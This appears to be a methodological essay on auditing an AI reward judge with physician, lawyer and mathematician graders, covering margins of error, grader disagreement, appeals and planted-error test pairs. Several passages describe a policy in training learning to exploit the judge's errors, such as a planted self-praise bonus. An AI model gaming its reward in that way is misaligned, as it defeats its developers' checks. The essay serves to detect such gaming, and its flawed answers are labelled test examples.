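Once the grades are in, the developer can estimate the margin of error without guessing how correlated the criteria within an answer are. It can draw 150 answers at random from the 150 it has, allowing repeats, recalculate the rejection rate, and do this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the margin. The developer should draw whole answers, with all their criteria, because drawing criteria individually would lose the correlation between them. If the sample has strata, it should redraw within each one and keep the sampling weights.

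Answers can form groups too. The 1,285 exchanges in the Mayo Clinic study came from 112 patients, about 11 each, and the published interval almost exactly matches one calculated as if all the exchanges were independent. If the correlation within a patient's exchanges were 0.2, the margin would be 2.4 points instead of 1.4. In a developer's audit, several answers to the same prompt form such a group.

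### More outputs or more graders

Physicians also differ in strictness, and grading more answers doesn't average that out. Suppose that physicians' rejection rates typically differ from the profession's average by 5 points. If three physicians share the grading equally, their combined rate will typically be off by 5/√3 = 2.9 points. Combining this with the sampling error for ρ = 0.2 widens the developer's margin from 3.0 to 6.4 points, which puts the upper end at 21.4%, over the limit. With ten physicians, the margin is 4.3 points and the upper end is 19.3%.

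Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that ignoring graders' habits can lead to underestimating how many ratings are needed. They used real ratings to simulate two models, one that matched human raters and one with 30% of its ratings randomly altered, and asked how many ratings a statistical test needed to tell them apart. For social media comments rated for toxicity, 500 ratings seemed enough when the simulation treated each comment's raters separately, but the test needed 2,500 when the simulation kept together the batches of 20 comments that the same people had rated. These were lay raters making subjective judgments, and physicians applying a clear rubric should disagree less with one another.

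The developer also has to decide how many physicians should read each answer. With 300 gradings, one physician could read each of 300 answers, or two could read each of 150. If physicians never made mistakes, a second reading would add nothing and the larger sample would always be better.

But physicians do make mistakes, and in an audit those mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose the judge gives one verdict per answer and is wrong on 5% of them, and each physician independently misjudges 5% as well. A single physician will then disagree with the judge on

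(0.05 × 0.95) + (0.95 × 0.05) = 9.5%

of answers, nearly double the judge's true error rate. If two physicians read each answer and a third settles the splits, the panel is wrong on only 0.7% of answers, and the measured rate is 5.7%. At those rates, 300 answers with one reading would give an interval of about 6.2% to 12.8%, which misses the true value of 5%. With two readings, 150 answers would give about 2.0% to 9.4%. The second interval is wider, but it is in the right place.

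A second grader therefore helps most when the judge is rarely wrong, because physicians' mistakes then make up much of the measured error. It is better to pay for more answers when the judge errs often or when the developer is looking for rare failures. More answers are also better for comparing the judge's error rates at two checkpoints, since the same physicians' mistakes inflate both rates by similar amounts.

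When the question is partly a matter of opinion, the balance can shift much further towards more graders per answer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran similar fixed-budget simulations on five sets of ratings, covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. On each set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the models apart on at least one metric, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten people rate each item. Extra raters helped most with metrics that compare the whole spread of opinion rather than just the majority view. Physicians' overall grades, given without a rubric, are closer to matters of opinion than whether an answer mentions kidney damage, so the developer might collect three or four overall grades per answer on a smaller set of answers.

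Measuring how well the physicians agree takes an even larger sample. The cardiac study had 15 surgeons and 150 case comparisons in total. It measured the surgeons' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, and its intervals were so wide that the lower end was between 0.25 and 0.34 in four of the five categories, which counts as poor to fair.

### Letting the judge grade everything and physicians a subsample

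The developer can use the judge's grades, which it already has for every output, to estimate how physicians would have graded the answers they didn't read. Jane Paik Kim of Stanford University works out the savings in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. The judge grades all N outputs, and experts grade a random share π of them. The estimate combines the judge's grades for all N outputs with a correction based on the answers the experts read. If the judge predicts the experts' grades poorly, the estimate is less precise but still valid, as with stratified sampling.

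Let n* be the number of expert gradings that would give the same precision without the judge's help. Then

σ²/n* ≈ (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − R²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the experts' grades, and R² is the share of that variance that the judge's grades predict. The first term in the brackets would remain even if experts read everything. The second is the price of having them read only some of it. Solving for n, the number of expert gradings, gives

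n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²))

In Kim's example, the target n* is 200, R² is 0.70 and the judge grades 2,000 outputs. Experts then have to grade 2,000 / (1 + 9/0.3), or about 65 outputs. If the judge graded only 400, they would have to grade 93. Having the judge grade more outputs can never bring the number experts must grade below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. Most of the reduction comes early, and going from 2,000 to 10,000 judged outputs lowers the number by only four.

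Kim illustrates the value of varying the review rate between groups with two groups of 500 outputs, a predictable one with an R² of 0.8 and another with an R² of 0.3, and the same target of 200. The cheapest design has experts grade 33 outputs from the predictable group and 61 from the other, 94 in all. A badly chosen split, with 150 from the predictable group and 45 from the other, costs more than twice as much. The obvious split, grading the same share of both groups, would take about 102 gradings, so the cheapest design saves only about 8.

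An R² of 0.70 is optimistic. In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions on Chinese law, three legal experts and an AI judge used expert-written rubrics to score answers from six models, none of which had been trained against that judge. The judge agreed with each expert on 79.4% of criteria on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.589. If the judge and experts credit similar shares of the criteria, this kappa corresponds to an R² of about 0.35, and reaching an effective sample of 200 would take at least 130 expert gradings.

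Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass-or-fail scores, methods of this kind cannot cut the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, however many outputs the judge grades. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot conversations, larger savings were rare and came only when the best models judged much weaker ones. An inexpensive judge grading a policy that keeps improving is close to the opposite case.

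High agreement doesn't guarantee large savings, because the savings depend on correlation. There are none for the developer's primary number, the share of the judge's *credits* that physicians reject. The judge gave every criterion in that calculation the same verdict, so the verdict can't help predict which ones physicians will reject, and R² is zero. The judge's verdicts do help estimate how good the policy's answers are overall, where R² in the developer's example is about 0.58.

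To estimate the primary number with fewer expert gradings, the developer needs another predictor, such as the verdicts of an AI reference panel. Suppose the AI panel rejects 300 of the 1,800 credited criteria. Physicians agree with 180 of those rejections and also reject 90 criteria that the AI panel accepts. The two agree on 88% of the criteria, but the AI panel's verdicts explain only 32% of the variance in the physicians' verdicts (R² = 0.32), so using them can save at most about a third of the physicians' work.

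Unlike the reward judge's grades, the panel's verdicts cost extra. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that the best share of outputs to send to experts depends on the relative price of the two kinds of grading and on how large the AI's errors are. With Kim's formula, the most precise result for a fixed total cost comes from

π = √((price of an AI grading / price of an expert grading) × (1 − R²)/R²)

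If a physician's grading costs 500 times as much as the panel's and R² is 0.32, physicians should grade about 6.5% of the outputs. If physicians grade 150 outputs, the panel would grade about 2,300.

The developer also has to choose the panel's members and decide how to combine their verdicts. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) point out in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* that both steps use human labels, and that testing the final combination requires labels that neither step has used. They compared ways of combining up to seven AI judges on four public benchmarks. Simple methods, such as a weighted average, had lower error than a table of every pattern of verdicts in 16 of 20 comparisons. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 patterns, so 150 gradings would leave most patterns with one example or none. Combining verdicts by a majority vote fixed before grading needs no labels.

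The developer should not rely on an R² measured before training, whatever the predictor. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can overstate R² and lead to too few expert gradings. Training makes any pilot unrepresentative, since the policy learns to write answers that the judge scores highly and physicians don't. If the developer plans for an R² of 0.70 and the true figure has dropped to 0.30, its 65 gradings are equivalent to 92 gradings instead of 200. It would need 145 to reach the equivalent of 200.

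The estimate is still valid in that case, and its margin of error will be wider to reflect the lost precision if it is calculated from the new grades. In practice, physicians can grade the answers in two batches, with the first used to estimate R² at the current checkpoint and to decide the size of the second. It is safer to assume a low R² from the start, because at worst the physicians will grade a few more answers than necessary.

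### What the grading costs

Published timings suggest that a careful medical grading takes about ten minutes. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, junior physicians took a median of 10.9 minutes per evaluation, with the middle half of their times between 8 and 15 minutes. Senior physicians took a median of 9.8 minutes. Each evaluation involved reading about 3,000 words of notes and a summary of about 330 words, then rating the nine attributes. According to the review *Artificial Authority*, an AI judge using the same instrument took 22 seconds.

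The medical developer's physicians have no patient notes to read, but they must check 20 criteria and explain their rejections, so ten minutes per answer is a reasonable guess. Two physicians each grading 150 answers would need 50 hours in total. If a third physician settles disagreements on 22.5% of the answers, that adds about 34 gradings and brings the total to about 56 hours. The prices below assume a fee of $150 an hour, or $25 per grading, but fees vary widely by country and specialty.

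| Design | Gradings | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 answers, one physician each | 150 | 25 | $3,750 |
| 300 answers, one physician each | 300 | 50 | $7,500 |
| 150 answers, two physicians, third on 22.5% | 334 | 56 | $8,350 |
| 300 answers, two physicians, third on 22.5% | 668 | 111 | $16,700 |

The time per grading is the figure most likely to be wrong. At 23 minutes each, a rough estimate of the mathematicians' pace in QEDBench, the 334 gradings would take 128 hours and cost $19,200. The developer can check this figure by timing the practice round before committing to a sample size.

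Junior physicians might do some of the grading for less money. Croxford and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior physicians' scores, but the comparison covered only 48 summaries, too few to show that the two groups are interchangeable.

Legal grading can look far cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid each of their three experts about $1.50 per question, or about $221 in total for 50 questions. If that fee covered the answers from all six models, each expert earned about 25 cents per answer for checking an average of 19 criteria. At ten minutes per answer, that would be $1.50 an hour, so they presumably worked much faster. Writing the reference answers and rubrics cost far more, between $44 and $74 per question for each expert, and about $154,000 in total for 872 questions. A developer that needs experts to write its rubrics could therefore spend much more on the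 rubrics than on an audit.

Each additional physician must also be paid to prepare before grading starts. Ten practice answers and an hour of discussion take about 2 hours 40 minutes, or $400 per person at the assumed rate, so preparing ten physicians instead of three would cost an extra $2,800. In the earlier example, using ten physicians instead of three reduced the margin of error from 6.4 to 4.3 points. With three, the margin would have stayed above 5.6 points no matter how many answers they read.

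## What to do when the experts disagree

If two physicians grade each of the medical developer's answers, they will often disagree. HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, includes many cases in which two or more physicians marked the same criterion in the same answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians split on 22.5% of those cases. Giving a third physician the casting vote works if one of the first two overlooked something, but not if the criterion is unclear or the patient left out an important fact, because the third physician then has to guess as well.

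### Four causes of a split

Suppose two physicians disagree on whether an answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril meets the criterion on kidney damage. Their written reasons will usually show why:

| Cause | What the reasons show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One physician quotes a sentence about the kidneys that the other missed | Point out the sentence and correct the mark |
| An ambiguous criterion | Both quote "may affect other organs", but only one counts it as a kidney warning | Decide what the criterion requires, reword it and regrade every answer it applies to |
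| Missing facts | One assumes a healthy patient, the other a patient with kidney disease | Have the criterion say what a good answer does without that fact, such as asking for it |
| Real professional disagreement | Both read the same words and assume the same facts, but judge the risk of a short course differently | Keep both verdicts |

In mathematics, most disagreements between graders seem to come from oversights. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and clarified the instructions when they had caused the disagreement. Most of the time, though, one grader had overlooked an error in the proof, which clearer instructions could not have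 prevented.

The grading form can also cause splits. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a grader who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still pick one, so two people with the same opinion can give opposite marks. They propose letting graders select every verdict they consider reasonable. In their comparison of five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable verdict. Judging toxicity is more a matter of taste than judging kidney damage, so the loss is probably smaller in medicine. But adding a box for "either verdict is defensible" takes almost no effort, and it separates the fourth cause in the table from the other three.

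### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high by luck. If nearly every answer passes, two physicians who never read the answers and pass nearly everything will also agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the experts agree only as often as expected by chance.

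In HealthBench, physicians marked 77.0% of criteria as met. Two physicians who each passed 77% at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases. They actually agreed on about 77.5%, so

κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

If only half the criteria had passed, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.55. As the policy improves from one checkpoint to the next, physicians pass more of its answers, and kappa can fall even though the physicians disagree no more often than before. The developer should therefore report raw agreement and the pass rate next to every kappa.

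The same effect shows up when the pass rate is very low. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQADE, a benchmark in which physicians marked short answers by five AI models as correct or incorrect. The weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, got 13.6% of the shared questions right. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of its answers, with a kappa of 0.618. They agreed on fewer of the larger Gemma 3 27B's answers, 82.9%, but kappa was higher, at 0.656.

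Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two graders, missing grades, and scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two grades. With squared differences, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

A high alpha on total scores is therefore easier to reach than a high kappa on single criteria. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) report an alpha of 0.87 between two groups of Korean lawyers, seven people in all. An AI model built the rubrics from real court judgments, turning each judgment into a tree of the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions. The lawyers checked whether AI-written analyses of 44 problems, with 300 issues in total, raised each issue and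 reached the court's conclusion on it.

The 0.87 is for total scores out of 10, so two lawyers can disagree on individual issues and still give the same total. Five of the ten points depend on whether the analysis predicted the court's final order. Lee and colleagues also left out cases in which the court has discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering. The result shows that lawyers can grade very consistently when a court has already settled the question, but an audit of advice to clients would include many questions that no court has settled.

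| Source | Unit graded | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | One criterion in one answer | 77.5% | κ ≈ 0.36 |
| MedQADE | One short answer | 84.1% | κ = 0.612 |
| Open Proof Corpus | One proof | 90.4% | κ ≈ 0.80 |
| Issue-tree rubrics | Total score out of 10 | – | α = 0.87 |

The kappas for HealthBench and the proofs are estimates based on overall pass rates of 77% and 43%. People trained in the field gave all of these grades, but none of the studies used answers from a policy that was still being trained.

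These numbers all measure agreement, not accuracy. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which tests AI models on unsolved research problems, warns that its evaluators may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they wrongly accept or reject an answer. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate an error rate from agreement by assuming that each of two graders errs with probability p, independently of the other. The agreement rate is then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p = 5%. But two graders who miss the same subtle gap count as agreeing, so the true error rate could be higher.

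### Comparing a judge with a panel

MedQADE also shows how easily a comparison can make an AI judge look better than it is. Ten physicians graded the same 200 questions, and kappa between pairs of physicians averaged 0.612. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the panel's majority verdict. These figures don't show that the judge was more reliable than the physicians, because the two comparisons differ. A majority of ten evens out individual errors, so almost any grader will agree more with the majority than with a single physician.

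Philipp and colleagues therefore compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709, slightly above the judge's. The change matters much more for a weaker judge such as GPT-5.4 Mini, whose kappa of 0.616 seems to match the physicians when compared with 0.612 but is well below 0.709. A developer with only two physicians per answer cannot make this comparison, so it is worth having the whole panel grade a small shared set. Even if a judge did match the physicians on ordinary answers, that would not show that it will remain reliable when used in training.

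The direction of the disagreements also matters. In the Korean study, the best AI judges reached alphas of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers. Gemini 2.0 Flash often credited issues that the lawyers considered missing or wrong, but rarely rejected issues they had credited, because it accepted legal concepts that were merely similar to the right one. If two lawyers differ through carelessness, each should be stricter about half the time. A judge that is nearly always more lenient is making a consistent mistake, which a policy can learn to exploit.

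### Replacing graders or rewriting items

HealthBench suggests that a developer facing many splits would achieve little by replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians. OpenAI's original 2025 analysis, by Arora and colleagues, found that an AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The grader's macro-F1 was 70.9, while the score between physicians ranged from 57 to 73 depending on the theme. The analysis listed many possible causes of disagreement, including ambiguous criteria, specialization and tolerance of risk, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

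Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of variation in 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Physicians' general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% varied from case to case. It includes real differences between answers, since some meet a criterion and others do not, as well as disagreement between physicians about the same answer. Judging by how often physicians split, the real differences account for roughly 20 of the 81.8 points, and disagreement for reasons other than general strictness accounts for roughly 60.

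When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no detectable difference when physicians graded cases in their own specialty. The specialty result is weak evidence against matching physicians to prompts, because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases he or she had graded.

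Physicians' strictness still affects the audit's total. It accounts for 2.4% of the variance, which means that physicians' pass rates typically differ from the average by about 6.6 points, slightly more than the 5 points assumed when calculating how many physicians to hire.

Missing information had a much clearer effect on splits. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of HealthBench's prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

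| Kind of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds that physicians would disagree by 2.55, while real medical ambiguity left the odds almost unchanged (a factor of 1.01). Physicians apparently find it easy to agree that an answer should admit uncertainty when the medicine is uncertain, but harder to agree when each of them has to imagine the rest of the patient's history.

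Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure understates the effect. If experts had split on the cases with missing information as rarely as on the clear ones, they would have split on 13.2% of the cases in this set instead of 19.2%, a drop of nearly a third. Rewriting the incomplete prompts could reduce splits by at most this much, because those prompts may also be harder to grade for other reasons.

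The developer can't add missing facts to a prompt after the policy has answered it, because the answer was to a different question, but it can reword the criterion. For example, if the patient has not mentioned any kidney disease, experts are likely to disagree over "States whether ibuprofen is safe for this patient." Changing the criterion to "Asks about kidney disease, or says that it would change the advice" avoids this problem. The developer should make the same change in the training rubrics, because the reward judge's scores have also depended on guesses about the missing facts.

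Some of the remaining disagreement is probably due to individual physicians grading the same case differently on different occasions. HealthBench can't show how much, because no physician graded the same case twice. In a study by Jackson and colleagues, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies they had classed as atypical gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. The developer can check for this by slipping ten answers each physician has already graded into a later batch.

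### What each rule does to the error rate

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have dealt with this problem for decades, because many diseases have no error-free test to compare with. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) surveys how such studies use panels of physicians instead. In an audit of a reward judge, the rule for combining the experts' verdicts can matter more than the number of answers they grade.

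Suppose the judge credits 1,000 criteria and 50 of those credits (5%) are false positives. Each physician errs on 10% of criteria, independently of the others. A single physician correctly rejects 45 of the 50 bad credits but also wrongly rejects 95 of the 950 good ones. The physician therefore rejects 140 credits, which makes the judge's measured error rate 14%, nearly three times the true rate. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same effect for medical tests.

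A majority of three physicians is wrong only if at least two of them err, which happens on 2.8% of criteria. The reported rate is then

(0.05 × 0.972) + (0.95 × 0.028) = 7.5%

Other rules give very different results for the same judge and the same physicians:

| Rule | Reported rate if the true rate is 5% | Reported rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One physician decides | 14.0% | 26.0% |
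| Either of two can reject | 23.0% | 35.0% |
| Both of two must reject | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Two physicians, ignoring splits | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Majority of three, or a third physician on splits | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| Average of all marks | 14.0% | 26.0% |

Requiring both physicians to reject gives the right figure in the first column only by luck. Under this rule, the physicians miss 9.5 of the bad credits and wrongly reject 9.5 of the good ones, so the errors cancel. For a worse judge, the same rule gives too low an error count. Ignoring splits also works well here, but only because the example treats every criterion as equally hard. In a real audit, the physicians would split on many of the hardest criteria, which may be where the judge fails most often.

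Calling in a third expert only when the first two disagree, as was done for QEDBench where possible, gives the same result as a majority of three at lower cost. The first two physicians disagree on 18% of criteria in this example, so the panel needs 2.18 gradings per criterion instead of 3. The third physician still has to grade blind. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, a study of a blood test, three physicians voted without seeing one another's labels and could also answer "indeterminate".

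The developer should share the tie-breaking vote among several physicians. In most of MedQADE, two physicians graded each answer, and a tenth physician voted whenever they left at least one answer to a question without a majority. Of 18,000 answers, 2,770 had no majority at first, and the tenth physician's votes settled 2,537 of them. That left only 2% of the whole benchmark without a verdict, but about one answer in seven depended on one person's grading habits.

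Discussion is better than voting when physicians disagree about something they can look up. Suppose they are checking the developer's rule that the judge must never credit a missing emergency referral, and they read 60 answers that all contain a referral. With a 10% error rate, a single physician would report about six missing referrals. A majority vote of three would still report at least one in 82% of such audits, so a perfect judge would usually fail the audit. If the physicians look at the text together, they can find the referral in a minute. As with an AI critique, they should lock their first marks before they talk.

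### Keeping a split as a probability

When experts have real differences of opinion, a majority vote discards information about how divided they are. If three of ten competent physicians would reject a criterion that the judge credited, the vote still marks the judge as correct. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) makes this objection to majority voting in medical datasets and recommends measures that work directly with probabilities. In *Dichotomization of the reference standard* (2018), Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues simulated panels of physicians and argue that forcing them into yes-or-no decisions can bias the estimated accuracy of a test.

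With probabilities, the credit in this example counts as 0.3 of an error. But averaging doesn't remove slips. As the table shows, the average of all marks stays at 14% however many physicians the developer hires, because each makes mistakes at the same rate. That 14% fairly describes how often a physician would object to the judge's credits if the splits are differences of opinion, but it is nearly three times too high if they are slips. The developer therefore has to resolve the slips and fix the unclear criteria first, and use probabilities only for the disagreements that remain.

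More elaborate methods estimate how reliable each grader is. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) models each grader's pattern of errors and gives every item an expected credit instead of a vote. In the paper's tests, this ranked AI systems more consistently than majority voting when graders differed in quality. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judge was wrong to give an answer credit. If two equally reliable physicians check the answer and disagree, such a method treats their opinions as cancelling out and keeps the estimate at 5%, while a plain average would put it at 50%.

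If the developer knows the physicians' error rate e, it can also correct the total directly:

true rate = (reported rate − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reviews corrections of this kind, which assume that the test and the reference err independently. These corrections are also very sensitive to the physicians' error rate, e. If e were 8%, the same 14% would imply a true rate of 7.1%, and if e were 12%, it would imply 2.6%. The developer could report the corrected figure as a secondary result, but I would not let a judge pass the audit because of it.

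When physicians split 60 to 40 on a criterion, neither verdict is an error, but a judge that always gives the majority verdict will train the policy to give only that view. The developer should also check whether the judge favors the same view in nearly all answers about a disputed treatment and, if so, decide whether it wants a model that does the same.

### When the judge may be right

A developer whose judge does badly can object that the physicians are wrong, and the noise example shows that this is sometimes true. When the judge's true error rate is 5%, 95 of a single physician's 140 rejections are the physician's own mistakes. When it is 20%, 180 of the 260 rejections are correct. The more accurate the judge, the more often it is right when a physician disagrees with it. Training makes the judge less likely to be right in these disputes, because the policy learns to exploit the judge's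 errors.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics research calculations supplied by specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several more problems wrong than its final score of 49 out of 50 shows. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions, and all of the disputed answers turned out to be right. Astra was solving problems rather than judging answers, and repeating a calculation could settle each dispute. That makes the case similar to a dispute over a drug dose, but not to one over whether an answer is reassuring enough.

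A larger audit shows both the value of appeals and their main danger. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 308 cases from six benchmarks in which an AI model's answer had counted as wrong:

| What the physicists found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The question or its reference solution was faulty | 194 |
| The automatic grader had rejected a correct answer | 95 |
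| The model was wrong | 19 |

The first row supports the developer's objection, since people had approved those faulty materials. The second shows automatic graders making mistakes that experts had to correct. (On two of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues could not count such mistakes.)

On four of the six benchmarks, however, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had been marked wrong. One of these was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The physicists removed 86 of its 202 questions as faulty, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores nothing would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%. The removals may all have been justified, but nobody checked the 104 questions outside the review, and if the model had matched a wrong reference solution on any of those, it kept the credit. For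 another benchmark, CritPt, the official solutions were unavailable, so the physicists worked out their own, which is fairer because it tests accepted and rejected answers alike.

In medical testing, rechecking only the disputed results is called discrepant resolution. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration also singles it out for criticism in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. In an audit, a second physician would reread only the credits that the first one rejected, so the second reading could only remove errors from the judge's record. If each physician errs 10% of the time, a judge that is wrong on 22% of its credits would appear to be wrong on 18.6%, which is below the developer's 20% limit.

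A fair appeal step exposes the judge's wins to the same scrutiny as its losses:

1. The developer sends the panel's rejections to appeal, along with a random sample of the credits that the panel confirmed.
2. For every item, someone outside the panel writes a short case for "met" and a short case for "not met", each with a quotation or a source. The judge's own argument can go into one of them, without its name.
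3. Physicians who did not grade the item before read both cases in random order. They do not know the judge's verdict, the first panel's verdict or why the item is in the batch.
4. They can choose "met", "not met", "the criterion is unclear" or "either verdict is defensible".
5. If an appeal turns on a general point, such as a new guideline, the developer applies it to every graded answer, including those where it counts against the judge.

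The third step uses the same blinding as the first grading, which prevents what *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* calls incorporation bias.

In the developer's running example, physicians rejected 270 of 1,800 credits, or 15%, and confirmed the other 1,530. Suppose the appeal physicians reread all 270 rejections and side with the judge on 60. If the developer stopped there, it would report 210 errors, or 11.7%. Suppose the appeal physicians also reread a random 153 of the confirmed credits and find that 6 should have been rejected. The sample is a tenth of the confirmed credits, so the panel probably missed about 60 errors in all. That brings the estimated total back to about 270, or 15%.

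The estimate of 60 missed errors is rough (95% interval about 28 to 127), so the developer should have the physicians reread more of the confirmed credits if the result is close to the limit. It should also set the number before the first appeal, and publish the rates before and after the appeals side by side.

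## Testing the judge with answers built to expose its errors

Even after appeals, the physicians' grades cover only the answers that the policy writes now. The judge may have other flaws that the policy doesn't exploit yet, and a random sample will contain few or no examples of them. When Wang and colleagues planted flaws in a judge, a policy training on instruction-following tasks began to exploit a bonus for self-praise only around step 478. An audit at step 400 would probably have missed the flaw, though it was there from the start. A developer who waits for a flaw to appear in the sample may find it too late. In five of the six runs in which a policy began to exploit its bonus, the share of answers with the rewarded feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps.

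Auditors can also write test answers with known errors and check whether the judge detects them. The results must stay out of the estimated error rate, because the test answers were not sampled from the policy's output and so have no inclusion probability. Suppose the judge is wrong on 15 of 150 randomly drawn answers, or 10%. Adding 60 test answers, half of which the judge grades wrongly, would raise the figure to 45 in 210, or 21%. Adding 60 that it grades correctly would lower it to 7%, even though the policy's answers are the same in both cases.

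### Building and grading a pair

A physician takes an answer that the panel has graded as good and makes it worse in one way that would matter to the patient, keeping the length, tone and layout the same. The reward should fall. The physician can also take a bad answer and improve only its presentation, in which case the reward should not rise. Each test also needs a control, usually a paraphrase of the original, to show how much the reward moves when nothing important has changed.

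Here is one example from each field:

| Question | Original answer | Planted error | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine:** How often do I take methotrexate tablets for rheumatoid arthritis? | Once a week | Once a day | On the same day each week |
| **US law:** Must a court accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute? | No. Under Loper Bright (2024), the court decides for itself what the statute means. | Yes, under Chevron (1984). | No. Since Loper Bright, the agency's reading does not bind the court. |
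| **Mathematics:** Prove that the limit of these continuous functions is continuous. | Shows that the functions converge uniformly, so the limit is continuous | Shows only that they converge at each point, and draws the same conclusion | Shows that the limit is a uniform limit of continuous functions, and is therefore continuous |

One faulty answer says to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly, which can kill a patient. Another relies on Chevron, which the Supreme Court overruled in Loper Bright. The third is a proof that assumes continuous functions converging at each point must have a continuous limit. The functions x, x², x³ and so on are a counterexample, because they converge at every point from 0 to 1 to a function that jumps at 1. All three answers read as smoothly as the originals.

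A second specialist then reads the three versions in random order, without knowing which contains the error, and says which are equally good and what is wrong with the others. If the paraphrase has changed the meaning, the first specialist rewrites it. If the second specialist misses the planted error, the first should point it out before anyone discards the pair, because errors that a physician overlooks but accepts as serious once they are pointed out are among the most useful to test.

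The judge grades each version separately, using the same rubric and instructions as in training. Because a judge can give different scores to the same text, it should grade each version several times. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe free software from the research organization RAND that generates such tests, including identical copies and versions that differ only in spacing or indentation. They tried it on four AI judges with student essays and safety benchmarks. On all but one benchmark, the judges were least reliable when only the layout had changed. This is weak evidence because each test used only about ten answers, but adding a layout control takes almost no extra work.

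The main result is the share of pairs in which the reward moves in the right direction. Suppose the physicians build 60 pairs with planted errors. The reward falls by more than the paraphrases usually change it in 42 pairs, barely changes in 13 and rises in 5. The judge passes 70% of the tests, with a 95% interval from 57% to 80%. The 13 pairs with little change count as failures because training won't steer the policy toward the correct weekly dose if a daily dose gets the same reward. The interval applies to tests of this kind, not to the policy's own answers.

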